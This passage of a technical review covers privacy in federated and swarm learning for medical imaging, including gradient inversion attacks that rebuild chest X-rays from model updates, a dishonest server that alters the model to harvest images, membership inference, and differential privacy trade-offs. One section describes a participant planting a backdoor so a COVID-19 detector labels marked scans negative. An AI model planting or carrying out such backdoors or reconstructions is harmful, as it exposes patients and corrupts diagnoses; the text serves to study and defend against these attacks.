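The paper's formula for merging with unequal weights divides by the number of hospitals one time too many. In the three-hospital example, it would give 0.19 instead of 0.57. This is probably a misprint, and most of the experiments used a plain average anyway.

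Swarm learning prevents any one organisation from controlling the project, but it does not by itself hide the updates. The leader needs the other hospitals' weights to merge them, so if the role rotates, many hospitals get the access that a single server used to have. A hospital may find that worse, since the others could be its competitors. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues say that swarm learning can incorporate differential privacy and encryption, which would address this. Their claim that it "completely fulfils local confidentiality regulations by design" is too strong unless these are added.

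### What the swarm experiments tested

The COVID-19 experiments used blood transcriptomes, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a blood sample. This takes specialised laboratory work, unlike the blood counts in CURIAL. The researchers suggest the method could help when a disease is new and has no specific test, because it detects the body's response rather than the virus.

In the first experiments, with plenty of cases at every site, the single-site models did about as well as the swarm model. When the researchers gave some sites very few cases, as at the start of an outbreak, the models from those sites got worse, while the swarm model matched one trained on pooled data. All the models perform worse when the disease is rare among the people tested, and even the swarm model's F1 score fell when there was one case for every 44 people without the disease.

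A more realistic experiment used samples from European medical centres with different mixes of age, sex and severity. Six centres each contributed 80% of their data for training and the rest for testing. The swarm model had a higher AUC than any centre's own model, and the single-centre models failed on samples from other centres. The same happened when the researchers trained on three centres and tested on a fourth.

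The study's abstract also mentions more than 95,000 chest X-rays, which were unrelated to COVID-19 and came from the American archive that DeGrave and colleagues used for comparison images. The swarm model outperformed the single-site models at recognising collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and infiltration. The paper lists COVID-19 diagnosis from X-rays and CT scans as something to explore.

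The researchers simulated every swarm, holding the data together and running between 3 and 32 imaginary sites on two servers, as *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* also points out. The experiments are therefore good evidence that merging models without a fixed server loses little accuracy, but much weaker evidence that real hospitals could agree on whom to admit to such a network or keep it running. Bai and colleagues suspected that swarm learning was not ready for large projects because the computation would grow exponentially with the number of participants, but they did not test this.

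Swarm learning has since been applied to other problems. *Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it for bone fractures in a study of several centres. *SwarmMAP* uses it to identify cell types from gene activity. One drawback of keeping the data apart is that the method does not correct for differences between laboratories, because no site can see the others' data. Analysts with pooled data commonly remove these differences first.

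### The finished model and dishonest participants

Neither approach protects the finished model. UCADI's researchers published their model and set up a website where people could upload a CT scan and receive a diagnosis. If a model has memorised something about a patient, that information could leak from the model even if the server never saw the updates. The sum of the updates can also be revealing. In the keyboard example, Bonawitz and colleagues note that the server would still learn that at least one user had typed a particular word, though not which one. If three hospitals train a model together and the sum shows that one of them has treated a patient with a very rare disease, an outsider who sees the sum can narrow the patient's location to those three hospitals.

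A participant can also sabotage the model. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that all users follow the protocol, but *SAFELearning* (2021) describes what can happen if one does not. The server cannot see individual updates, so an attacker can submit any weights, and the server often has no patient data of its own to test the result on. The attacker could plant a backdoor, which makes the model work normally except on inputs with a certain feature. For example, a COVID-19 detector might label every scan with a small mark in one corner as negative.

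Suppose hospital C reports a weight of 50 instead of 0.90. A server that can see each hospital's weight (0.60, 0.40 and 50) can detect the outlier, or largely ignore it by taking the median, 0.60. A server that receives only a masked or encrypted sum cannot calculate a median or identify the hospital responsible, so hiding the updates makes sabotage easier. In swarm learning, the leader can see the weights, and the software can merge them by taking the median, although the published experiments used averages. But a dishonest leader could change the merged model. The blockchain controls who may take part, which deters outsiders, but it cannot show whether an authorised hospital trained on correctly labelled scans.

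## Rebuilding patients' images from model updates

Hospitals have reason to hide their updates from the server because an update can reveal information about patients. An attack called gradient inversion reconstructs training data, such as a chest X-ray, from the update that a site sends. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2019 and still disagree about whether it would work on a real hospital project. A reconstructed X-ray would be a privacy risk even without a name on it. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, a study of chest X-ray models, lists the patient's identity and age among the things such an image can reveal.

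### Why an update contains the data behind it

A gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as one of its weights rises. Training calculates a gradient for every weight and uses it to decide how far to move that weight. To see why gradients contain the data, take an image with only two pixels, of brightness x₁ and x₂, and one unit in the first layer of a network. The unit calculates

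z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is the bias, a number that the unit adds whatever the image. Let g be the rate at which the error changes as z rises. Raising b by a tiny amount raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for b is g. Raising w₁ by a tiny amount raises z by x₁ times that amount, so the gradient for w₁ is g × x₁. In the same way, the gradient for w₂ is g × x₂. Anyone who divides a weight's gradient by the bias's gradient is left with the pixel.

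Suppose the server receives gradients of −0.1 and −0.35 for the two weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the two pixels: −0.1 ÷ −0.5 = 0.2 and −0.35 ÷ −0.5 = 0.7. The same division recovers each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 X-ray. It also works if the site takes one training step and sends its changed weights instead of the gradients, because in the simplest kind of training each change is the gradient multiplied by a fixed step size, which cancels out.

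Sites normally train on several patients at a time, in groups called batches, and average the gradients. The table adds a second patient.

| | Pixels | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.2 and 0.7 | −0.1 and −0.35 | −0.5 |
| Patient B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.27 and 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.085 and −0.16 | −0.1 |

Dividing the averages gives −0.85 and 1.6, which resemble neither patient's image and are impossible pixel values if 0 is black and 1 is white. If both bias gradients had been negative, the result would have been a blend of the two images. But averaging protects some patients less than others, because a layer has many units. If one unit responds to patient A's image and stays at zero for everyone else's, its gradients come from patient A alone, and dividing them recovers the image.

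Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2022) call these bias attacks in *Recover User's Private Training Image Data by Gradient in Federated Learning*. The attacks need a first layer in which every input has its own weight. CURIAL's network, which fed 27 measurements into ten units, began with such a layer, but each hospital's update combined thousands of records. Networks for X-rays usually begin with small filters that slide across the image, so each weight's gradient mixes many parts of it. The attacker has to search for the image instead.

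### The first reconstructions

The 2019 method, Deep Leakage from Gradients, searches in four steps:

1. The attacker, who has the current model and a site's gradients, makes up an image of random dots.
2. The attacker calculates the gradients that this image would have produced.
3. The attacker measures how far they are from the real ones.
4. The attacker adjusts the dots to reduce the difference, and repeats the process until it stops shrinking.

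The survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* describes the images rebuilt from a single update as highly accurate copies of the training images. But the method worked only on images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and it was too slow for large images or batches.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, removed some of these limits. They compared only the direction of the two sets of gradients, not their size, used a faster search method, and favoured images with similar neighbouring pixels, as in most photographs. They recovered high-resolution images from small batches when they had the gradients from one training step.

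Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging*, used this attack to test their defences, which included adding noise, on a federated model that looked for pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They reported that the attack recovered no usable image. *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation* (2021) extended the test to models that outline organs or tumours. To attack the larger of these models, the attacker also needed the outline that went with the scan, which an outsider would seldom have. With noise added, the attack again recovered no usable image.

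### Hatamizadeh and colleagues' test with COVID-19 X-rays

These early attacks relied on sites freezing certain running averages during training, which hospital projects seldom do. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the mean and spread of the images in the current batch. The network also keeps running averages of both for later use. In the early experiments on medical images, the sites froze these averages, so the attacker could reproduce their calculations exactly.

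Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, showed that the attack by Geiping and colleagues fails when the averages change, and built one that works. The new attack uses the current global model and failed without it. It estimates the changed averages from what the site sends, and begins its search from an average chest X-ray, calculated from a public archive, instead of random dots.

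They tested the attack on public X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people, in a simulation with nine sites. Eight sites had between 8 and 512 images and trained in batches of four or eight. The ninth had a single image. Each site made one pass through its images per round, for 100 rounds.

The attack recovered the ninth site's X-ray well enough to pick it out from all the images in the study. At the other eight sites, the rebuilt images were no closer to any patient's X-ray than the average X-ray the search started from. Even an update based on a single step with eight images was enough to protect one of those sites. In later rounds, the rebuilt images looked like convincing chest X-rays but matched no patient in the training data, because the attacker had learned what chest X-rays look like in general.

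Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk. All of them worked at NVIDIA, which benefits from that conclusion because it makes the federated learning software they used in the experiments. At least two, Holger Roth and Mona Flores, also co-wrote the EXAM study. But they designed a stronger attack than the existing ones and published its code, so others can check the result. The more important limits are that they tested one type of network and did not try attacks that use image-generating AI.

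### The dispute over realistic conditions

Two studies from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about how well gradient inversion works. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who followed the training protocol but had strong advantages. Each update came from one image and one training step, and the attacker knew the image's label. Of five modern networks tested at 224 by 224 pixels, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture, which turned almost entirely to noise when a second image was added to the batch. The other four yielded faint colours at most. Three object-detection networks also resisted the attack when the sites trained them normally.

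The attack's success depended on small design choices. ResNet-18, a common network in medical research, exists in two versions that differ in whether they normalise signals before or after each filter. The attack worked on the version that normalises before and failed on the other, although the two are the same size. Freezing the running averages made the resistant version vulnerable too, which fits what Hatamizadeh and colleagues had found.

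Most members of Valadi's team work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, so they too have an interest in the answer. They tested each setting on a single image and warn that their conclusions do not cover common medical set-ups. Hospital researchers often use small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the combinations that the attack broke. Their study also excluded attackers with an image generator trained on similar pictures.

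Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GradInvDiff*, gave the attacker such a generator, a diffusion model they had trained on public medical images. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random dots and gradually removing the noise. At each step, they adjusted the image towards one that would produce the site's gradients. They attacked ResNet-18 and LeNet, a small early network.

They scored the results with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. On blood cell images of 64 by 64 pixels, the score fell as the batch grew:

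| Images in the batch | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| 4 | 0.582 | 0.499 |
| 8 | 0.524 | 0.390 |

On chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, with one image in the batch, the new attack scored 0.716 with LeNet and 0.471 with ResNet-18. The 2020 attack scored 0.264 on the same X-rays with ResNet-18. The new attack did much better than all four older attacks on a measure designed to reflect how similar two pictures look to people.

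The evidence from Wang and colleagues is too limited to support their conclusion that the attack works in practical conditions, including large batches. Eight images is a small batch, and they attacked gradients from one batch at a time, whereas a hospital usually trains on many batches before it sends anything. The scores are also hard to interpret. In the experiments by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, an average chest X-ray already scored 0.37 against a real patient's, and a rebuilt image could score about 0.5 without being recognisable. A generator trained on chest X-rays will produce a plausible chest whatever gradients guide it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify a patient from the rebuilt images. They also do not state whether they kept the images they attacked out of the generator's training data, and including them would have made the images easier to rebuild.

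A test on a real medical model partly supports the more cautious view. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) attacked a model that turns brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans. Even with one image per batch and 30,000 rounds of adjustment, the attack recovered only the rough shape of the head, with a structural similarity of 0.16. But it used the 2019 method, so the result gives little reassurance about an attacker with a diffusion model.

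None of these studies shows an attacker recovering an identifiable image when a hospital trains on hundreds of patients before each update and the server follows the rules. The studies by Hatamizadeh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do give grounds for concern about sites that send an update after every few images, especially if the network is small.

The dispute has already affected a hospital project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion might expose patients' information from the shared weights, although such an attack would be difficult, and the project went no further. The pilot used tables of measurements, and there is much less evidence about gradient inversion on such data than on images.

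### A server that alters the model

All these attackers are "honest but curious", meaning they run the training as agreed and only study what they receive. A dishonest server can do far more, because it supplies the model that the hospitals train.

*Harvesting Private Medical Images in Federated Learning Systems with Crafted Models* (Shi, Haque and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called MediLeak that exploits this. The server inserts extra layers at the front of the model, so that every pixel again has its own weight and the division in the two-pixel example becomes possible. It also sets up the units to respond to different levels of overall brightness, so that comparing neighbouring units separates one image from the next. Equally bright images come out blended, but with enough units most images are recovered separately. The attacker needs similar images to set the brightness levels,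 and can get them from public chest X-ray archives.

The attack also defeats secure aggregation. The server sends the altered model to the hospital it is targeting and sends the others a version designed to make their updates zero. The server still learns only the sum of the updates, as the cryptography guarantees, but that sum equals the target hospital's update.

Shi and colleagues tested MediLeak on a large public collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays and on a set of small medical images. They recovered hundreds of images at once within seconds, and could not tell the copies from the originals by eye. The copies worked nearly as well as the originals for diagnosing disease. An attacker could therefore see individual patients' images and also build a usable copy of the hospital's dataset, which federated learning was supposed to prevent.

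A hospital could detect the attack by comparing the model it receives with the agreed design, which would reveal the extra layers. Hospitals could also compare their copies with each other and find that they differed. Without such checks, the attack could go unnoticed. CURIAL's hospital staff started the training by clicking numbered shortcuts, and nothing in such a routine would reveal an altered model. Even if the researchers who run the server are honest, an intruder who took control of it could carry out the same attack.

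*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) examined a case between the two kinds of server. Developers increasingly take a large model trained by someone else and adjust only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. The sites then send far fewer numbers, which should give an attacker less information. The study used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. With so few gradients, the attacker often recovered the right patches but put them in the wrong places.

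Badiya and colleagues had the server specify a model with extra trainable weights that record each patch's position. The gradients for these weights helped the attacker put the patches in order. The server announces this design, which slightly improves the model, so a site would have no obvious reason to object. With one image per update, structural similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on small photographs of everyday objects. On photographs of faces it rose from 0.24 to 0.585, and the people were recognisable in the reconstructions.

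The gains were smaller with 16 or 32 images in a batch. When each site trained for several steps on 16 images before sending its update, the score reached only about 0.22. Strong noise stopped the attack. The study shows that sending fewer numbers is not a reliable protection, but it included no medical images, so it does not show how much a hospital's scans would leak.

### Finding out who was in the training data

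Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a given person's record was used to train the model. It works because models usually fit the records they have seen more closely than new ones. The attacker must already have the person's record, or something close to it. Membership can still be sensitive, because it reveals a diagnosis if every patient in the dataset had COVID-19. In EXAM, where as many as 95% of a site's cases could be negative, it would reveal little more than a visit to an emergency department.

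Centrally trained models have the same weakness. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues attacked such models, including some trained on hospital discharge records from Texas, and identified which records had been used in training more accurately than by guessing. According to Raggio and colleagues, later work found that federated models are no more resistant and that the updates give an attacker more information.

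Raggio and colleagues measured how much the updates help an attacker, using their MRI model trained on data from four hospitals. The attacker was a server that already had the scans it was testing. For each scan, it calculated the change the scan would cause in the model and compared the direction of that change with each hospital's update. A close match with one hospital's update and weak matches with the others suggested that the scan came from that hospital's training set.

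The attack reached a near-perfect AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 at the four hospitals, although the same study had found gradient inversion almost useless against this model. A model that resists one attack can therefore still be highly vulnerable to another. However, each hospital had only 14 to 29 patients and used about 70% of them for training, while the network had nearly 27 million weights. A model can easily memorise so few patients, and one trained on more patients would probably leak less. The hospitals also used different scanners, and it is unclear how far the attack recognised individual patients rather than the scanner.

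Secure aggregation, which masks the separate updates that the attack needs, lowered the AUC to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 without reducing the quality of the artificial CT scans. Raggio and colleagues describe all four figures as near random, but 0.23 is not, because an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77. It is probably a chance result from a small number of scans, since masked updates look like random numbers. Secure aggregation does not protect the combined model from other membership attacks.

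### What raises and lowers the risk

The risk of reconstruction depends most on the number of images behind each update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that increasing either the batch size or the number of local steps made reconstruction harder. Extra steps were especially effective because the attacker has to guess how the running averages changed at each one. A hospital can therefore reduce the risk by training for longer before it sends an update, although its copy of the model then drifts further from the others. Data on phones and watches is at greater risk because each device may hold only a few records.

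Image size also affects how well the attack works, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the network's design. When Valadi and colleagues adapted Swin-T and its successor, SwinV2-T, to 32-by-32-pixel images, the attack rebuilt the images accurately. It recovered almost nothing from SwinV2-T at 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking scans to reduce the computation needed for training may therefore make them easier to reconstruct, though a smaller scan also contains less detail.

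How much an update leaks at each stage of training depends on what the site shares. Gradients usually shrink as a model improves, so some researchers have designed defences that weaken over time. But when sites also sent their running averages, Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that updates from round 90 gave clearer images than updates from early rounds. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, explain that the averages become more accurate as training continues. Medical images within one dataset also resemble each other, which makes the averages steadier and more useful to an attacker. Their defence, which adds noise to the sensitive parts of each image, is therefore stronger in later rounds. Starting from an already trained model also increases leakage, but few medical projects could practically start from scratch.

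A hospital can withhold its running averages, which made the attack by Hatamizadeh and colleagues fail. But each hospital then has a slightly different model, so there is no single model to publish. Valadi and colleagues also found that an attacker without the averages could estimate them from similar images, and that this worked better than earlier attacks that had the averages.

The attacker's position determines which of these precautions help. An outsider who has only the finished model has no updates to invert and can only use attacks such as membership inference. A participating hospital sees how the combined model changes from round to round, but each change mixes the updates of all the other hospitals, so the attack is harder than it is for the server, unless only two hospitals take part. Secure aggregation protects the separate updates from a server that follows the rules. In tests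 by Shi and colleagues, large batches and secure aggregation both failed against a server that alters the model, so the hospitals have to inspect the model before they train it.

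## Differential privacy for chest X-ray models

Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit what the finished model reveals about the patients whose records trained it. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update, and inspecting the model exposes a server that has altered it, but neither sets this limit. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy in 2006 for database statistics, and researchers have since applied it to models that read chest X-rays. The noise makes the models less accurate, so researchers disagree about how much is needed to protect patients.

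### What epsilon guarantees

Take a training program M and a set of records D. Let D′ be the same set with one record added or removed. The program makes random choices, so either set could lead to many different models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every group S of possible models,

P(M(D) falls in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) falls in S) + δ

where e is about 2.718. No outcome may become more than e^ε times as likely because one person's record was in the data. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Researchers usually set δ to about one divided by the number of records.

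Differential privacy's guarantee holds regardless of what else an attacker knows or what anyone later does with the model. Deleting names gives no comparable guarantee, since the Guardian found a UK Biobank volunteer using only their birth month and an operation they had had.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the data, which is odds of 1 to 1. If δ is small enough to ignore, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's estimate can rise to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). The table also covers an attacker who starts at 1%.

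| Epsilon | Odds can grow by a factor of | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.3 | 57% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits for an attacker who knows every other record in the data, and a real attacker would normally do much worse. Still, a budget of 8 guarantees very little by itself. In the insurance example from Rahimian and colleagues, the drop from $600 to about $5 assumed an epsilon of 1. Their formula multiplies the stroke risk in the general population, 0.01%, by e^ε − 1. At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee would allow the insurer's estimate of the risk to rise by up to 30 percentage points. The heart condition raises it by only two points, so the guarantee would no longer limit the premium.

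### Private training step by step

The usual method of differential privacy changes how a model learns from each batch of images. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 medical studies, gives the equations. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024), the largest early test on chest X-rays, shows typical settings.

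1. The program draws a random batch. Each of the 153,502 training images had a chance of about 8 in 10,000 of entering any one batch, so a batch held about 128 images.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for every image, where ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit. The limit was 1.5.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, divides by the batch size and moves the weights.
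5. It adds the cost of the step to a running count of the privacy budget.

Suppose a model has two weights and clipping limits each X-ray's gradient to a length of 1.5. An unusual X-ray produces the gradient (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the program multiplies it by 1.5 ÷ 5 to get (0.9, 1.2). An ordinary X-ray with the gradient (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, so the program leaves it unchanged. No X-ray, however unusual, can contribute a gradient longer than 1.5 to a training step.

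The noise therefore has to hide a pull of at most 1.5, and its size does not depend on the number of images in the batch. With a standard deviation of 1.5 on each weight, the noise would overwhelm the combined pull of two patients. But 128 images pulling the same way could have a combined pull of 192, which the noise would barely affect. So private training preserves patterns that many patients share but tends to lose those that only a few show.

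Each training step reveals a little more about the images, and a property called composition makes it possible to track the total privacy loss. Under the simplest rule, the losses add up, so 100 steps at 0.1 each would give a total loss of at most 10. The Aachen model took about 180,000 steps, which would use up any sensible privacy budget under that rule. Researchers therefore use tighter formulas that also account for how rarely each image enters a batch. They choose the amount of noise in advance so that the budget runs out on the last step.

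Training on a small collection requires more noise for the same epsilon, because a batch of a given size is a larger share of the collection and each image is used more often. Most of the medical AI tools approved by American regulators were trained on fewer than 1,000 cases, according to Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues.

### One image, one patient or one hospital

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by one record, and the researcher decides what counts as a record. In the Aachen study, it was a single X-ray. The full collection had 193,311 X-rays from 45,016 patients, an average of just over four each. By the simplest rule, a patient with four images has four times the privacy budget. At an epsilon of 0.29 per image, that raises the ceiling on an attacker's certainty from 57% to 76%. Someone who spent weeks in intensive care might have dozens of X-rays, and therefore much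 weaker protection.

Differentially private training can protect whole patients by clipping the combined gradient from all of one person's images, or by using a single image per person. Both methods require knowing which images belong to which patient, and some public collections don't include that information.

Differential privacy can also protect an entire hospital's data, so that the model would come out nearly the same if the hospital had never taken part. This makes sense for federated learning across phones, because each phone holds one person's data. In a project with twenty hospitals, the noise would have to hide the influence of about a twentieth of all the data, mostly to conceal which hospitals took part, which they announce anyway.

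Private aggregation of teacher ensembles is an alternative that gives hospital-level protection with less noise. In this method, described by Mohammadi and colleagues, separate "teacher" models, each trained on its own share of the data, vote on the diagnosis for unlabeled public images. The program adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the noisy results. If each hospital trains one teacher, changing one hospital's data can change at most one vote, for example turning a 14 to 6 vote for pneumonia into 13 to 7, and modest noise hides that difference. The method needs many hospitals and a supply of public images, and each image the teachers label uses up some of the privacy budget.

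### Where the noise goes in federated training

In a federated project, the server can add the noise after combining the updates, or each hospital can add it before sending its update. If the server adds it, the finished model is protected, but the server still sees the original updates. If the hospitals add it, even a dishonest server receives only noisy updates, but the total noise is greater. For example, if twenty hospitals each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise partly cancels, and the sum has a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20), compared with 1 if a trusted server adds it once.

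Secure aggregation narrows the gap because the server sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates. Each hospital can therefore add a small share of the noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the shares combine to give a standard deviation of 1. The protection weakens if several hospitals drop out or secretly reveal their noise to the server, so cautious teams add somewhat more.

### The cost on 193,000 chest X-rays

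Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used X-rays from the university hospital in Aachen, which radiologists had labelled for eight findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and signs of pneumonia. They started with a network already trained on about 210,000 American chest X-rays, then trained it further on the Aachen images at several privacy budgets. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the findings, on 39,809 test images.

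| Patients | Test images | No privacy | Epsilon 7.89 | Epsilon 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39,809 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
| Men | 25,360 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Women | 14,449 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 1,165 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 80 and over | 5,370 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

At an epsilon of about 1, the AUC was 0.850, a loss of nearly 0.05. That loss is probably acceptable in a model that helps radiologists decide which X-rays to read first, but it is too large for one that sends people home without a second look.

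The researchers concluded that private training "largely does not amplify discrimination" by age, sex or other illness. The results support this for sex, but less so for age. The gap in AUC between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 0.035 without privacy to 0.052 at the strictest privacy budget. Group size doesn't explain the age gap, because patients under 30 were the smallest group and the model performed best on them throughout. The researchers suggest that younger people's X-rays are easier to read, since they hold still, breathe in fully and have fewer other conditions. AUC also fell most for findings on which the non-private model already performed poorly. At an epsilon of 7.89, it fell by 0.038 for congestion and by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung.

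The same team trained a model to find pancreatic cancer on 975 CT scans, each from a different patient, without pretraining. The AUC was 0.997 without differential privacy, 0.993 at an epsilon of 8, and 0.868 at an epsilon of 0.29. Under strict privacy, the AUC fell about twice as much as it had on the X-rays.

### Federated tests

In the 2022 study *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Joceline Ziegler and colleagues added the noise at each site. They divided public X-rays of adults and children among 36 simulated hospitals, five of them large and some with only one or two images. They trained two common neural networks to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality.

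| Privacy budget | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| Epsilon 10 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| Epsilon 6 | 0.937 | 0.764 |
| Epsilon 3 | 0.854 | 0.711 |
| Epsilon 1 | 0.800 | 0.622 |

The noise-free results did not show that ResNet50 would do so much worse under privacy, so a project has to test its network with the noise switched on. Many sites had only a handful of test images, and a lucky result at one of them can raise the average, so DenseNet121's score of 0.937 at an epsilon of 6 is weak evidence that privacy did not reduce accuracy. At the large sites the AUC fell by about 0.03 at epsilons of 6 and 10, and by 0.06 at 3. The earlier federated study of children's pneumonia by Kaissis and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.92 to 0.89 at an epsilon of 6.

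The researchers then tried to rebuild patients' images with an improved version of the 2019 gradient inversion attack. Without noise, the attack produced recognisable X-rays only when the sites had frozen the batch normalisation layers. Sites must freeze or replace those layers for private training, because the layers mix the images in a batch and clipping requires a separate gradient for each image. Preparing a network for differential privacy can therefore make it easier to attack until the noise is added. With noise, the attack failed at every privacy budget from 1 to 10. A classifier that predicted patients' sex from the images rebuilt from ResNet50 had an AUC of 0.69 without noise and 0.49, about chance level, with it.

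*Efficient differential privacy enabled federated learning model for detecting COVID-19 disease* (Ahmed, Maddikunta and colleagues, 2024) combines federated learning with differential privacy to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. The model stops training early to reduce communication, which also uses less of the privacy budget, and it adjusts the amount of noise according to how sensitive the data appear to be. Noise that depends on patients' data can reveal information about them unless the privacy budget also covers the adjustment. Differential privacy makes a successful attack less likely, by an amount that depends on epsilon, so Ahmed and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that the method makes it "impossible for attackers to access sensitive data".

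The American and British governments ran a joint prize challenge from 2022 to 2023 to test federated learning with formal privacy guarantees. One of its two tracks covered pandemics and asked teams to predict who would be infected in the coming week, using records of a synthetic population's households, activities and contacts. The Carnegie Mellon University team that won the American pandemic track gave each site its own model, trained it with added noise, and pulled the models towards their average without making them identical. Averaging cancels some of the noise, while separate models allow for real differences between sites. A stronger pull therefore reduces the noise more but leaves less room for those differences.

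Contact data pose a problem that chest X-rays don't, because hiding a person's record does not hide their infection, which also shows in the records of the people they met. Rahimian and colleagues argue that privacy guarantees for such data have to cover the ties between people as well as each person's record.

### What a better starting point changes

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies available by March 2025. They found that models for well-structured imaging tasks could stay accurate under differential privacy, but strict privacy budgets often severely reduced performance on other tasks. Most of the studies did not check how the added noise affected different groups of patients.

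Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test since then, in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They trained the same network from five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries. The table shows the AUC, averaged over five findings and the five collections. The figures for an epsilon of 9 are averages of the results for each collection.

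| Starting point | No privacy | Epsilon up to 9 | Epsilon up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Everyday photographs, without labels | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, learned privately | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

Any pretrained network does well without differential privacy, but the choice of pretraining matters much more under a strict privacy budget, because a network already trained on chest X-rays has little left to learn through the noise. Tightening that network's budget from 9 to 1 lowered its score by less than 0.01. Its advantage was largest on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. There, at the strictest budget, it scored 0.905, compared with 0.594 for the network pretrained on labelled photographs.

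The result is less general than it looks. The network pretrained on chest X-rays had already learned the five findings the team tested, so this pretraining would probably help less with a new disease such as COVID-19. The network also lost its lead when the team trained on four collections and tested on Aachen's X-rays, which come mostly from intensive care. There, at the strictest privacy budget, it scored 0.662 and the network pretrained on labelled photographs scored 0.674.

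The researchers kept the version of each model that scored best on validation images and counted only the training steps up to that point. On this basis, they report that some models used as little as 0.2 of a privacy budget of 1. But they picked each version after comparing it with later ones, so strictly the guarantee holds only for the full budget of 1.

Pretraining gives the patients in the American chest X-rays no privacy protection if researchers treat those images as public, and this applies to the 2024 study as well. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore also pretrained a network with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 7.93. This lowered the later AUC by about 0.05, but at the strictest privacy budget the network still outperformed those pretrained on photographs by either method.

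Two further results would help a hospital with little data. Training only a small set of added weights (the LoRA method) beat training the whole network in 11 of 12 comparisons, because private training adds noise to every weight it trains. On two collections, LoRA roughly halved the performance lost to strict privacy. Pretraining on chest X-rays also reduced the loss for the patients whom the model served worst, usually those aged 70 or over. Strict privacy lowered the AUC for the worst-served group by 0.059 when the network was pretrained on chest X-rays, compared with 0.177 when it was pretrained on labelled photographs.

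### Is a huge budget still protection?

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* that the usual differential privacy guarantee defends against an attacker who hardly exists, one who already has the patient's image and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. They think patients care far more about someone reconstructing their scans from the model.

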